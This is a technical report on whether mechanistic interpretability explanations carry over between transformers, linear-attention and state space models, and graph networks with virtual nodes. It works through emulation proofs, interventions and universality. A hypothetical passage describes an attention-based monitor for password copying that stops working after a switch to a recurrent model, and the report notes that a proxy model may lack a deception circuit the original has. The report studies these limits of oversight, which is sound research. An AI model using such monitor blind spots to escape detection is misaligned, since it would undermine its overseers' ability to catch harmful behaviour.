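# Whether circuit-level explanations carry over between neural architectures that emulate each other

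## The question, and the background it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Researchers look inside the network for the parts that produce a given behaviour and describe what each part does. People who work on AI safety want such explanations because tests from outside can miss problems such as a harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger no tester thought to try.

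Most of the circuits described in language models come from a single architecture, the transformer. A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and how they connect, as opposed to the weights it learns in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that its methods were developed almost entirely on transformer language models. Some language models now use recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size memory along the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists 22 such models among 101 entries in a public gallery of open language models. All but one of the 22 also use attention, the transformer's own operation. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in November 2026, 69 of 93 layers are recurrent, according to Raschka's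 *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

This report examines whether circuit-level explanations of older neural networks also hold for newer architectures that can emulate them. Theory gives one reason to think they might. Proofs show that networks of one architecture can emulate those of another, that is, compute the same output from the same input, exactly or within a stated error. Graph networks can approximate attention, and recurrent networks can reproduce some forms of it. If a recurrent network can do what a transformer does, perhaps what researchers know about the inside of the transformer also applies to the recurrent network. That inference has several steps, and following them requires knowing what the architectures do and what a circuit is.

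### Four kinds of layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer does much of its computation on each token separately. The architectures differ mainly in the operation that moves information from one token to another.

In a transformer this operation is softmax attention. From the vector at position $i$ the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each by multiplication with a learned matrix. Its output at that position is

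$$y_i=\frac{\sum_{j\le i}\exp\!\left(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{D}\right)v_j}{\sum_{j\le i}\exp\!\left(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{D}\right)},$$

where $D$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The layer compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position up to and including $i$, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. A transformer layer runs several of these operations side by side, each with its own matrices, and each one is an attention head. The cost is considerable: the model must keep every earlier key and value, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

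Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, cut that cost by replacing the exponential with a product $\phi(q_i)^\top\phi(k_j)$. Here $\phi$ is a feature map, a fixed function of the vector; theirs keeps every entry positive. The query can now move outside the sum, so the layer can add up the past once and reuse the total:

$$S_i=S_{i-1}+\phi(k_i)\,v_i^\top,\qquad z_i=z_{i-1}+\phi(k_i),\qquad y_i^\top=\frac{\phi(q_i)^\top S_i}{\phi(q_i)^\top z_i}.$$

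This is linear attention. The matrix $S_i$ and the vector $z_i$ stay the same size however long the text gets, and the layer can discard each key and value after adding them. Together, $S_i$ and $z_i$ form a recurrent state, a memory that the layer updates at each token and reads to produce its output. Because no finite-dimensional $\phi$ reproduces the exponential exactly, linear attention computes a different function from softmax attention.

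State space models (SSMs) reach a similar place from another direction. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, give the general form

$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t^\top h_t,$$

where $x_t$ is one number from the input at time $t$ and $h_t$ is the state. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $B_t$ how the new input enters it, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out. In earlier models of this kind the three were constant. In Mamba, the best-known SSM for language, they depend on the input, so that the layer can let one token into the state and keep another out. Mamba also has a short convolution, which blends each token with the few just before it ahead of the state update. A Mamba layer therefore moves information by two routes, as Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Universality*: the convolution for near neighbours, and the state for anything further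 back.

Plain linear attention only ever adds to its state, and newer recurrent layers edit it. Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layer in the Kimi models, is one of those that *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) sets out. In the notation used above for linear attention, with $k_i$ now standing for the key after any feature map, its update is

$$S_i=D_iS_{i-1}+\beta_i\,k_i\left(v_i-(D_iS_{i-1})^\top k_i\right)^\top.$$

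The diagonal matrix $D_i$ decays the old state at a separate rate for each key dimension. The bracketed term is the difference between the new value and the value the decayed state already returns for this key. The layer writes only that difference, scaled by $\beta_i$, so a new value for an old key tends to replace the earlier value instead of adding to it.

Graph networks handle nodes and edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In a message-passing layer each node gathers messages from its neighbours and updates its own vector:

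$$x_i'=\gamma\Big(x_i,\ \tau_{j\in N(i)}\,m(x_i,x_j,e_{ji})\Big).$$

The function $m$ computes the message from node $j$ to node $i$, given the features $e_{ji}$ of the edge between them. The function $\tau$ pools the messages from the neighbours $N(i)$ in a way that ignores their order (a sum will do), and $\gamma$ combines the result with what the node already had. Usually $m$ and $\gamma$ are themselves small neural networks. Information moves one edge per layer, so a node needs many layers to hear from a distant one. A common remedy is a virtual node, an extra node joined to all the others:

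$$x_{\mathrm{vn}}'=\gamma_{\mathrm{vn}}\Big(x_{\mathrm{vn}},\ \tau_{j\in\{1,\dots,n\}}\,m_{\mathrm{vn}}(x_{\mathrm{vn}},x_j)\Big).$$

The virtual node then sends a message back to every ordinary node. Cai, Hy and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection Between MPNN and Graph Transformer*, liken the virtual node to a global memory. They compare this design with the graph transformer, which treats each node as a token and applies attention to all pairs at once.

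The virtual node and the recurrent state each hold one pooled summary, and every position that uses distant information has to read it from that summary. Softmax attention instead keeps the earlier positions separate and computes new weights over them for every query.

### What a circuit is, and how researchers test one

In associative recall, a model reads pairs of keys and values and must give the right value when a key is repeated. In the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 C, the letters are keys and the digit after each letter is its value, so the right continuation is 3, which followed C the first time. This sequence is a shortened version of an example in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025). The counterpart in ordinary text is copying, as when a model that has read a full name once can supply the surname when the first name appears again.

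A two-layer transformer can solve the task by induction. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information from each position to the next, so the vector at 3 records both that its token is 3 and that C came before it. In the second layer, an induction head at the final C produces a query that matches any position marked as following a C. It therefore attends to the 3 and copies it to the output. Barez and colleagues use this pair of heads as a running example.

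A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that produces a given behaviour, together with an account of what each part does. The components may be coarse, such as an attention head or a whole feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). They may also be features, which are directions or patterns in the network's activations that represent a recognisable property of the input. Activations are the numbers the network computes on a particular input.

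A plausible explanation of what two heads do could still be wrong, so researchers test it by intervening on the network. The crudest intervention is ablation, in which they set a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and check whether the behaviour suffers. If it does, the network needed that component, but ablation alone does not show what the component contributed.

Patching is more delicate. The researcher runs the network on an input $x$ but overwrites the activations of some components $S$ with reference values $\tilde h_S$, usually taken from a run on an altered input. If $M$ is a score for the output, such as the probability of the right answer, the effect of the swap is

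$$M\big(f(x)\big)-M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow\tilde h_S]})\big).$$

A finer version, path patching, overwrites only what one component sends to one other, and so tests a single connection.

An interchange intervention is a form of patching that tests a hypothesis about what an activation represents. It replaces the activation with the one the same network computes on a second input, chosen so that the hypothesis predicts the resulting output. For example, suppose the hypothesis is that the vector at 3 stores the information "C came before". Then copying that vector from a run on an intact sequence into a run where the first C has been changed to another letter should restore the right answer.

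Arora and colleagues ran this experiment on small models trained from scratch, with 32 key-value pairs in each sequence. They corrupted the key that the query asks about, then restored the original activation at one position between the first and second layers. In a transformer with vectors of 64 numbers, the probability of the correct answer was 99.9% on intact sequences and 5.5% after the corruption. It was 4.3% when they restored the activation at the key, 6.4% at the final query, and 99.9% at the value. So after one layer, the link between key and value is at the value's position, as induction requires. If the first layer had done the whole lookup, which Arora and colleagues call direct retrieval, restoring the activation at the query would have recovered the answer instead.

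These tests can show that a part is necessary. To check whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers overwrite everything outside it with activations from a corrupted run and see if the behaviour survives. Few circuits pass every test. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of behavioural variance, so an explanation is usually incomplete even in the network where it was found.

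Another difficulty is that some explanations use terms that apply only to certain architectures. "A particular head in layer 2 attends from the final C to the 3" can only be true of a network with attention heads, whereas "The network stores the key at the value's position and later looks it up there" could also be true of a recurrent network. Wang and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared a transformer with Mamba and found that the neurons in the transformer's feed-forward blocks have hardly any counterpart in Mamba. A mechanism is the series of intermediate steps by which a trained network gets from input to output, and whether two networks share one can depend on the level of detail at which it is described.

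### The universality hypothesis

The hope that circuits might carry over between networks predates most of this work on language models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that launched the study of circuits, focused on networks that recognise images. It defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Its third claim, labelled universality, was this: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." If that is right, a catalogue of circuits from a few well-studied networks would be useful for many others.

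Later writers have divided the universality claim into more specific ones. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which networks converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge. They find more support for the weak version. Wang and colleagues consider separately whether two networks differ in training settings, size, architecture, or the language and kind of data they handle. For example, similar circuits in a small and a large transformer are evidence that circuits carry over between sizes, but they don't show what a recurrent network would learn.

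Universality is a claim about what training tends to produce, whereas an emulation theorem is about what an architecture could compute with some choice of weights, whether or not training ever finds them. Neither implies the other. Two architectures might learn analogous circuits for an easy task even though one of them cannot match the other on hard ones. Architectures that can emulate each other perfectly might also learn to do the same task in different ways.

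### The four-step argument

Suppose that researchers have explained some behaviour in a network of architecture A, and that a safety claim rests on the explanation. Someone now wants to make the same claim about a network of architecture B, on the ground that B can emulate A. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Architecture B can compute what A computes.
2. A trained B that behaves like A uses the emulating construction, meaning the weights, or something close to them, that a proof of emulation writes down.
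3. B therefore has A's mechanism, at the level at which the explanation describes it.
4. The safety claim rests on nothing below that level.

If all four hold, the claim carries over, but each can fail even when the ones before it hold. Suppose a company runs a transformer that answers questions about its documents, and its engineers discover that the model copies passwords from those documents by induction. They install a monitor that reads the induction head's attention weights and raises an alarm whenever the largest weight falls on a password. A year later, the company switches to a recurrent model that gives equally good answers in every test, and the engineers want to claim they can still catch the copying.

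A recurrent model may be unable to match a transformer on a long enough document, even if the two agreed on every shorter document in the tests. The recurrent state has a fixed size and, as Raschka notes in *Hybrid attention*, cannot keep every earlier token as a separate entry.

A proof that the recurrent model can emulate the transformer shows that suitable weights exist. But training starts from random weights and adjusts them only to predict text well, so the trained weights need not resemble the ones in the proof. The recurrent model might do the whole lookup in one layer. Barez and colleagues raise the same worry about proxy models, the simplified copies that researchers build when the original is too hard to read. A copy can match the original's outputs through a different internal computation, so finding no "deception circuit" in the copy does not establish that the original has none.

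Even if training does find the construction, the construction may compute the output differently. A virtual node that collects one pooled sum can produce the same output as an attention layer without comparing any particular pair of positions. An explanation in which position $i$ weighs position $j$ would then be false of the graph network, even if one that involves only gathering and distributing information were true of it. The engineers' explanation, that the model stores the key at the value's position and later looks it up, might or might not hold for the graph network.

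Even if the explanation does carry over, and both of the company's models store and look up information in the same two stages, the monitor reads attention weights, which a layer that runs as a recurrence does not compute. The engineers could try to derive equivalent weights from the state updates, or build a new monitor that reads the state directly. Either way, they would have a new instrument and would need to check that it detects what the old one did.

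The conclusion can still be true even if a step in the argument fails. The recurrent model might learn induction because induction is a good way to do recall, as universality would suggest. But the engineers would have to intervene on the recurrent model itself to find out, because a theorem about which weights exist does not establish which weights their model has.

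## How graph networks can emulate attention, and what the proofs leave open

Cai and colleagues prove the first step of the argument for graph networks by showing that a message-passing network with a virtual node can approximate one attention layer of a graph transformer to any accuracy. They give three constructions, which differ in number of layers and in width, the length of the vectors the network works with. None uses the graph's own edges, so every message passes through the virtual node.

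A graph of three nodes is enough to compare them. Let the nodes have the features $x_1=(1,0)$, $x_2=(0,1)$ and $x_3=(0,0)$. Suppose that in a graph transformer node 1's scores for the three nodes, itself included, are $0$, $\ln 2$ and $0$. Their exponentials are 1, 2 and 1, so node 1 gives the nodes weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If the values are 4, 8 and 0, node 1's output is

$$\frac{1\cdot 4+2\cdot 8+1\cdot 0}{1+2+1}=5.$$

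Every emulator below also outputs 5 at node 1, but they differ in whether the weight of 1/2 that node 1 gives to node 2 exists anywhere inside them.

### Three constructions with the same output

The cheapest construction emulates linear attention. Suppose its feature map turns node 1's query into $(1,1)$ and the three keys into $(1,2)$, $(3,3)$ and $(2,1)$. The products are 3, 6 and 3, which give the same weights as before. Each node sends the virtual node its mapped key, and its mapped key multiplied by its value. The virtual node adds these up:

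$$\sum_j\phi(k_j)=(6,6),\qquad \sum_j\phi(k_j)\,v_j=(28,32).$$

These two totals make up linear attention's recurrent state. The virtual node sends them to every node, and node 1 multiplies each by its own mapped query, then divides the results to get $60/12=5$. Small feed-forward networks approximate the feature map, the products and the division. The number of layers and the width don't depend on the number of nodes in the graph, although the width can grow exponentially with the number of features per node.

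The network never computes the weight 1/2. It contains node 2's key and node 1's query, so a researcher could multiply them afterwards, but the network has already summed the keys by the time it uses node 1's query. Different nodes can produce the same sums. If nodes 2 and 3 instead had mapped keys $(2,2)$ and $(3,2)$ and values 12 and 0, the totals would still be $(6,6)$ and $(28,32)$, and node 1 would still output 5, but the corresponding attention weights would be 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12. Node 1 and the virtual node hold the same numbers in both cases, so a probe that reads only those two nodes can't distinguish a weight of 1/2 from a weight of 1/3.

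To emulate full softmax attention with a fixed number of layers, Cai and colleagues take an indirect route through DeepSets, a type of network that handles unordered sets. A DeepSets layer transforms each node's features separately and adds a transformed average over all nodes:

$$L(X)=XA+\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top XB+\mathbf 1c^\top.$$

The rows of $X$ are the nodes' features, $A$, $B$ and $c$ are learned weights, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Two rounds of message passing reproduce this exactly, because the virtual node can compute the average in one round and return it in the next. Segol and Lipman had already proved that DeepSets can approximate any continuous function that treats the nodes alike regardless of their order. Attention is such a function, so the virtual-node network can approximate it too.

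The drawback is the width the graph network needs. The theorem's bound is $d_{\text{out}}+d_{\text{in}}+\binom{n+d_{\text{in}}}{d_{\text{in}}}$ for $n$ nodes with $d_{\text{in}}$ input and $d_{\text{out}}$ output features. This is 13 for the three-node example and about 47 trillion for a hundred nodes with ten features each.

The binomial term suggests how such a network could work. In the example it equals 10, the number of products of at most three factors that can be formed from two features (1, $a$, $b$, $a^2$, $ab$ and so on). The averages of these products over three nodes determine the nodes' features, except for their order. Node 1 could then compute its output from its own features and these averages. It might reconstruct the other nodes and calculate the weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, or it might fit the output directly with some other formula. The theorem is true either way, so it doesn't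 show whether or where the network computes the weights. It also applies to every other continuous function of this kind, so it isn't specific to attention.

The third construction keeps the width constant and lets the number of layers grow with the graph. The virtual node takes the nodes one at a time. In round $k$ it selects node $k$'s features, and in the next round every node receives them, computes its own exponentiated score for node $k$, and updates two running totals. A last round divides one total by the other. For $n$ nodes this takes $n+2$ rounds. In the example, node 1 goes through these steps:

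| Round | Virtual node afterwards holds | Node 1's weighted sum of values | Node 1's sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $x_2$ | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | $x_3$ | 20 | 3 |
| 4 | a constant | 20 | 4 |
| 5 | a constant | 5, after division | no longer needed |

The weight is easy to find here because node 1's sum of weights grows by 2 in round 3, when node 2's features arrive. Dividing that increase by the final total of 4 gives 1/2. The attention layer computes its weights in parallel, while this network computes them one after another.

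The selection step needs a strong assumption. The virtual node selects node $k$ using its own attention score, which must be highest at node $k$ on every input the network will receive. Cai and colleagues show that this is possible only if no node's features lie in the convex hull of the others', or roughly "between" them. The three example nodes meet this condition because they are the corners of a triangle. If each node's feature were a single number, say 0, 1 and 2, the virtual node could never select the middle one. A more flexible attention function relaxes the condition, but each node's features must still come from their own region, well separated from the other nodes' regions.

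Intervening on these networks would reveal differences that their outputs do not. Suppose a researcher wants to know what node 1 would output without information from node 2. In the attention layer, she removes one weight and renormalises, and node 1 outputs 2. In the one-at-a-time network, she skips node 1's update in round 3 and gets the same answer. In the summing network, no single connection carries information from node 2 to node 1 alone. If she cuts node 2's message to the virtual node, every node's output may change. She would instead have to send only node 1 a pair of totals with node 2's share subtracted. In the DeepSets emulator, she would first need to find out how the particular network encodes node 2, which the proof does not help her do.

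So "node 1 takes half of its information from node 2" describes a step in two of the four networks. In the summing network, it describes a quantity a researcher can derive but the network does not use. In the DeepSets network, it may not describe anything. Knowing that a graph network emulates attention therefore settles the first step of the four-step argument but leaves the third open, even if we assume that training found one of these constructions.

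### The reverse result, and the limits of the constructions

In the other direction, a graph transformer can approximate message passing if it receives both nodes and edges as tokens, with suitable embeddings. Kim and colleagues proved this before the work on virtual nodes. Their proof relies on another family, invariant graph networks, which are at least as expressive as message passing.

*Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) makes a more direct connection by writing attention as message passing on a complete graph, where an edge joins every pair of nodes and the attention weight is part of the message. Conversely, a graph attention network, whose nodes weigh their neighbours' messages by attention, is a transformer that masks out all pairs without an edge. The rewriting is exact and keeps every pairwise weight, so an explanation in terms of those weights carries over too. What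 carries over therefore depends on the kind of graph network, because a network that sends everything through one hub, unlike one with an edge for every pair, lacks a place for each weight.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover what a network can represent, but not how efficiently. Direct attention takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, while the wide construction needs on the order of $n^d$, which is worse when nodes have more than two features. They suspect a deeper gap, because networks that compare pairs can efficiently approximate some functions of sets that DeepSets can match only with exponential width. They also do not expect a small virtual-node network to emulate every variant of attention. For example, they think, but have not proved, that a virtual node cannot reproduce a graph transformer that applies different attention weights to connected and unconnected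 pairs.

### One network for every graph size

Two of the three constructions depend on the size of the graph. For larger graphs, the wide one needs more width and the deep one needs more layers. Theorists call an approximation non-uniform if each graph size may have its own network, and uniform if a single network must serve all sizes. Graph transformers usually receive positional encodings, which are extra numbers that describe each node's place in the graph. *Distinguished in Uniform* (Rosenbluth, Tönshoff and colleagues, 2024) shows that if these encodings are rich enough to identify the whole graph, non-uniform approximation requires neither attention nor message passing. Even a two-layer perceptron, a plain network that has neither, can approximate any function on graphs up to a given size. The proof builds what the paper calls giant "look-up tables". The earlier proof that graph transformers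 are universal rests on the same principle, so it gives no reason to attribute their universality to attention.

Assuming that P ≠ NP and that one network must handle graphs of all sizes, neither graph transformers nor virtual-node networks can approximate every function, and each can compute something the other cannot. Rosenbluth and colleagues represent the transformers by GPS, a widely used design that combines attention with message passing.

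GPS cannot compute the square of the number of nodes. Its softmax attention takes a weighted average, and an average of bounded numbers stays bounded however many there are. On graphs without edges and with bounded features, GPS's output therefore stays bounded as the graph grows, while the output of a virtual node that sums can keep growing.

The converse example uses graphs with $l$ nodes of one type, $l\cdot r$ nodes of another, and no edges. Nodes of the same type remain identical throughout, so a virtual-node network has only the two counts to work with. Its outputs turn out to be combinations of powers of $l$, $r$ and $1/(1+r)$. Softmax attention weighs the two types exponentially and produces fractions such as

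$$\frac{3+2re^{9}}{1+re^{9}}.$$

Rosenbluth and colleagues use such fractions to build a target function that GPS computes exactly. For any given virtual-node network, once $r$ is large enough, its error on this function grows without limit as $l$ increases.

This doesn't contradict the theorems on full attention, which allow the network to grow with the graph. Rosenbluth and colleagues note that the summing construction for linear attention is uniform, meaning that one network works for graphs of every size. Awkwardly, the only uniform construction of the three is also the only one that never computes a pairwise weight.

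Uniformity matters to interpretability because people want an explanation to hold on untested inputs. If the one-at-a-time network built for three nodes is given a graph with four, it still makes three selections, divides, and stops. Unless one of those selections lands on the fourth node, that node has no effect on the output. A researcher who had tested the network only on three-node graphs would have confirmed that each node weighs all the others, but that explanation is false for a four-node graph.

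Trained networks show a similar break. Rosenbluth and colleagues trained a virtual-node network and GPS to predict the squared number of nodes, using 100,000 random graphs of 10 to 50 nodes, and tested them on graphs of up to 200. The virtual-node network was accurate throughout. GPS's error was low up to 50 nodes and rose rapidly beyond that. The explanation that GPS counts the nodes and squares the result would have passed every test on graphs of the training sizes. The contrast was weaker on the function that favours attention. GPS could in principle have computed that function exactly, but both networks' errors grew outside the training range, the virtual-node network's about twice as fast.

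### What virtual nodes do in standard designs and after training

The networks in the proofs have elaborate message functions. The virtual nodes that people usually train are simpler, and Southern, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Virtual Nodes*, analysed a standard version that takes a plain average of the node vectors. They asked how much node $i$'s vector changes when node $k$'s vector changes slightly two layers earlier. For all nodes $k$ more than two steps away from $i$, the answer is the same:

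$$\frac{\partial h_i^{(\ell+1)}}{\partial h_k^{(\ell-1)}}\ \text{does not depend on } k.$$

Unlike an attention layer, this virtual node cannot give each distant node a different weight, but that result covers only a single exchange through the virtual node. Earlier layers can change what each node contributes to the average, for instance by computing the products of keys and values that the summing construction needs. A whole network may therefore respond unequally to distant nodes even though each pass through its virtual node weights them equally.

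Southern and colleagues then tested whether graph transformers use their ability to weight nodes differently for each receiving node. They replaced every row of GPS's attention matrix with the average row, so that all nodes received the same mixture. The averaged weights can still differ between source nodes, but they no longer depend on which node receives the information. Accuracy went from 98.05% to 98.18% on MNIST (handwritten digits turned into graphs) and fell from 72.3% to 71.5% on CIFAR10 (small photographs). Results on two peptide datasets barely changed. On three of the four datasets, then, the pairwise weights added almost nothing to a single shared summary of the kind a virtual node provides. In those cases, an explanation based on pairwise weights would be misleading even for the transformer it came from.

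A transformer can also develop something like a virtual node during training. In *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) multiplied attention matrices across layers to trace how information flows. Transformers with unrestricted attention developed "reference nodes", to which all other nodes attended strongly. Transformers with a bias towards nearby nodes attended mostly to themselves, yet reached similar accuracy on several of the datasets. El and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of transformer run different algorithms. That is plausible, but the evidence consists of attention patterns in models with at most two layers and two heads. They did not intervene on the reference nodes to test whether predictions depend on them.

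For networks with an actual virtual node, the evidence is mostly about how far information travels. Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, define a network's range at node $u$ as the average distance of the nodes that influence it, weighted by the size of their influence:

$$\hat\rho_u=\frac{\sum_v\left|\partial F_u/\partial x_v\right|\,d(u,v)}{\sum_v\left|\partial F_u/\partial x_v\right|}.$$

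Here $F_u$ is the network's output at $u$, and $d(u,v)$ is the number of steps between the two nodes. On an image-region labelling task, adding a virtual node to a simple graph network increased both its range and its score. On the peptide tasks, it increased the range with little or no gain in performance. Trained networks evidently pass distant information through the virtual node.

That finding also changes the interpretation of an older experiment, which had seemed to show that global information was essential. Cai and colleagues removed all the ordinary edges from a peptide network and left only the virtual node. The network scored 0.649, against 0.593 with only the ordinary edges and 0.662 with both. With better-tuned training, Rosenbluth and colleagues report 0.686 for the same type of network without a virtual node and 0.673 with one.

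Trained virtual nodes tend to perform worse on tasks that require telling nodes apart. *Chi-Geometry* (2025) tests whether networks can recognise chirality, the handedness of a molecule, and finds a virtual-node network less accurate than one that passes messages between all pairs. *Short-Range Oversquashing* (2025) describes a task in which many messages must pass through one central node only a step or two away. For this task, message-passing networks need wider vectors as the graph grows, and adding a virtual node hardly helps because it is another central node.

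Some newer designs restore attention to the hub. The virtual nodes in *Extending the RANGE of Graph Neural Networks* (2025) use it both to collect information and to send it out. A researcher can read the attention weights in such a network, but each one links a node to the hub, so the summing problem remains for pairs of ordinary nodes.

None of these measurements shows what a trained virtual node stores. *MINAR* (2026) extracts circuits from graph networks by adapting edge attribution patching, a fast way to estimate how much a network's loss would change without a given internal connection. Applied to the connections into and out of a virtual node, it could show which of them a behaviour depends on. Finding out what they carry would still require interchange interventions on the virtual node's vector.

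## How recurrent models can emulate attention, and where they cannot

A recurrent state is a pooled summary, like a virtual node, but it is more closely related to attention, because a linear-attention layer and its recurrence are the same layer with the same weights and a different order of operations. Training therefore doesn't have to discover the emulation, so this equivalence settles the first two steps of the four-step argument. It doesn't settle whether an explanation in terms of attention weights remains useful when the layer runs as a recurrence. The equivalence also holds for only some forms of attention, which don't include the softmax attention used in most transformers.

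### One function, two orders of calculation

Leave out the normaliser $z$ for now, and let $q_t$ and $k_s$ stand for the query and key after any feature map. The output of linear attention at position $t$ is then

$$y_t^\top=\sum_{s\le t}(q_t^\top k_s)\,v_s^\top=q_t^\top\sum_{s\le t}k_s v_s^\top=q_t^\top S_t .$$

The first expression is the attention form, with a score for every earlier key, and the last is the recurrent form, which needs only the running total $S_t$. They are equal because multiplication distributes over addition. Dao and Gu therefore treat masked attention as a function and the two forms as algorithms for computing it. People often use the word "attention" without distinguishing the function from the algorithms.

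The same argument works for some state space models. Substituting the state update into itself repeatedly gives

$$y_t=\sum_{s\le t}C_t^\top\left(A_tA_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1}\right)B_s\,x_s .$$

In Mamba-2, the successor that Dao and Gu designed around this result, each $A_t$ is a single number $a_t$ times the identity matrix. The numbers can move to the front, and the coefficient of $x_s$ becomes

$$M_{ts}=(a_t a_{t-1}\cdots a_{s+1})\,(C_t^\top B_s).$$

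$C_t$ acts as a query, $B_s$ as a key and $x_s$ as a value. The product of the $a$'s is a mask that reduces the weight of older tokens. If every $a$ is 0.9, a token ten steps back keeps about 35% of its original weight. Dao and Gu call this correspondence state space duality, and *Mamba-3* (2026) describes its layer in the same terms.

The layer matches linear attention with a fading mask. Its weights can be negative and needn't add up to one, so it shouldn't be described as a weighted average of earlier tokens. Dao and Gu's title, *Transformers are SSMs*, is broader than their result, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the connections "only relate to certain flavors of attention".

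### Hidden attention matrices

The original Mamba gives each coordinate of the state its own decay rate, so its $A_t$ is diagonal and doesn't reduce to one number. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed that one can still write the layer as a matrix acting on the sequence. For a state with $N$ coordinates, the entry that links position $t$ to position $s$ is

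$$\tilde\alpha_{ts}=\sum_{m=1}^{N}C_t[m]\left(\prod_{r=s+1}^{t}A_r[m]\right)B_s[m].$$

Each channel (one coordinate of the vectors that pass through the layer) has its own matrix of this kind, which is a sum of $N$ simpler matrices. Ali and colleagues compare a small vision Mamba that has 384 channels with a similar transformer that has three attention heads. With a state of $N = 16$ numbers per channel, one Mamba layer would have 6,144 of the simpler matrices, compared with three in the transformer layer.

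A researcher can inspect and name three attention patterns, as with the previous-token head and the induction head, but not thousands per layer. Ali and colleagues therefore average the matrices over channels before they trace influence from layer to layer. Averaging can hide a token's influence. If one channel gives a token a weight of 0.5 and another gives it −0.5, the average is zero even though both channels use the token. However, the matrices are less varied than their number suggests, because all channels share the same $B$ and $C$ and the matrices differ only through decay rates and step sizes. A good summary by groups of channels may exist, but it doesn't follow from the algebra.

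The algebra doesn't even fix one matrix per channel. Ali and colleagues' version covers only the state update and leaves out the short convolution before it, the activation function and the gate that rescales the result. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, put these parts back:

$$H=G\,\tilde\alpha\,Z\,M .$$

Here $M$ is the convolution written as a matrix, and $Z$ and $G$ are diagonal matrices for the activation and the gate. Mamba's activation function equals its input times the sigmoid of that input, so the activation can be written as a multiplication by treating the sigmoid as a coefficient. The same approach gives matrices for Mamba-2 and two other recurrent designs, Griffin and RWKV. On images and text, the fuller matrices explain predictions better than the earlier ones.

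An entry of $\tilde\alpha$ refers to what enters the state at position $s$, which the convolution has already mixed with the few tokens before it, while an entry of $H$ refers to the token at $s$ itself. The question "How much does position $t$ attend to position $s$?" therefore has two answers for the same layer. The method also applies very widely, because one can write almost any activation function as its input times a coefficient that depends on the input, so an attention-like matrix is weak evidence about how a layer works.

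A large entry in a hidden matrix doesn't mean that the model relies on that token. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) finds that in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a large language model without attention, the hidden matrices put more weight on the first token in deeper layers. Transformers show a similar pattern, known as an attention sink. But *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) cut the final position's links to the first token and found that GPT-2, a transformer, depended strongly on that token, while no Mamba model, including Falcon-Mamba, showed such a strong dependence. The findings may be compatible, because *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* also reports that most first tokens converge to a vector with only one entry that isn't close to zero, and a large weight on a nearly empty vector contributes little.

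### Cutting one link

Cutting a link is where the two forms of the same layer differ most, as a small example shows. Suppose an unnormalised linear-attention layer reads three tokens with keys $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ and values 2, 3 and 5. The state is

$$2\,(1,0)+3\,(0,1)+5\,(1,1)=(7,8).$$

A query of $(1,0)$ returns 7. In the attention form, the query's weights on the three tokens are 1, 0 and 1, so the 7 is the sum of 2 from the first token and 5 from the third.

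Now take a text of two tokens, with keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and values 7 and 8. The state is again $(7,8)$ and the same query again reads 7, this time all from the first token. The state alone doesn't determine which token contributed what. (A normaliser would distinguish these two texts, because it adds up the keys and gives $(2,2)$ for one and $(1,1)$ for the other. It doesn't help in general: the graph example with equal totals and different weights included a normaliser.)

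Suppose a researcher wants to know what the query would have read without the third token. In the attention form, she sets one weight to zero and gets 2. The recurrence has no such weight, so she has to recover the third token's key and value, subtract their product $(5,5)$ from the state, apply the query to the remaining $(2,3)$ to get 2, and then restore the original state. If she doesn't restore it, a later query of $(0,1)$ will read 3 instead of 8. If the recurrence has decay, she must also work out how much the token's contribution has faded.

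Some interventions are easier in the recurrence:

| Intervention | Attention form | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Cut one query's link to one token | Set one weight to zero | Change the state for one read, then restore it |
| Hide a token from all later positions | Set a column of weights to zero | Skip one write |
| Swap in the memory from another text | Replace all earlier keys and values | Overwrite the state once |

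Rewriting the layer thus preserves its function, and any description of that function, but changes which interventions are simple. This matters because researchers mostly confirm circuits with simple interventions. For example, "the query takes 5 of its 7 from the third token" is true of the layer in both forms, but testing it takes one edit in the first form and a calculation in the second.

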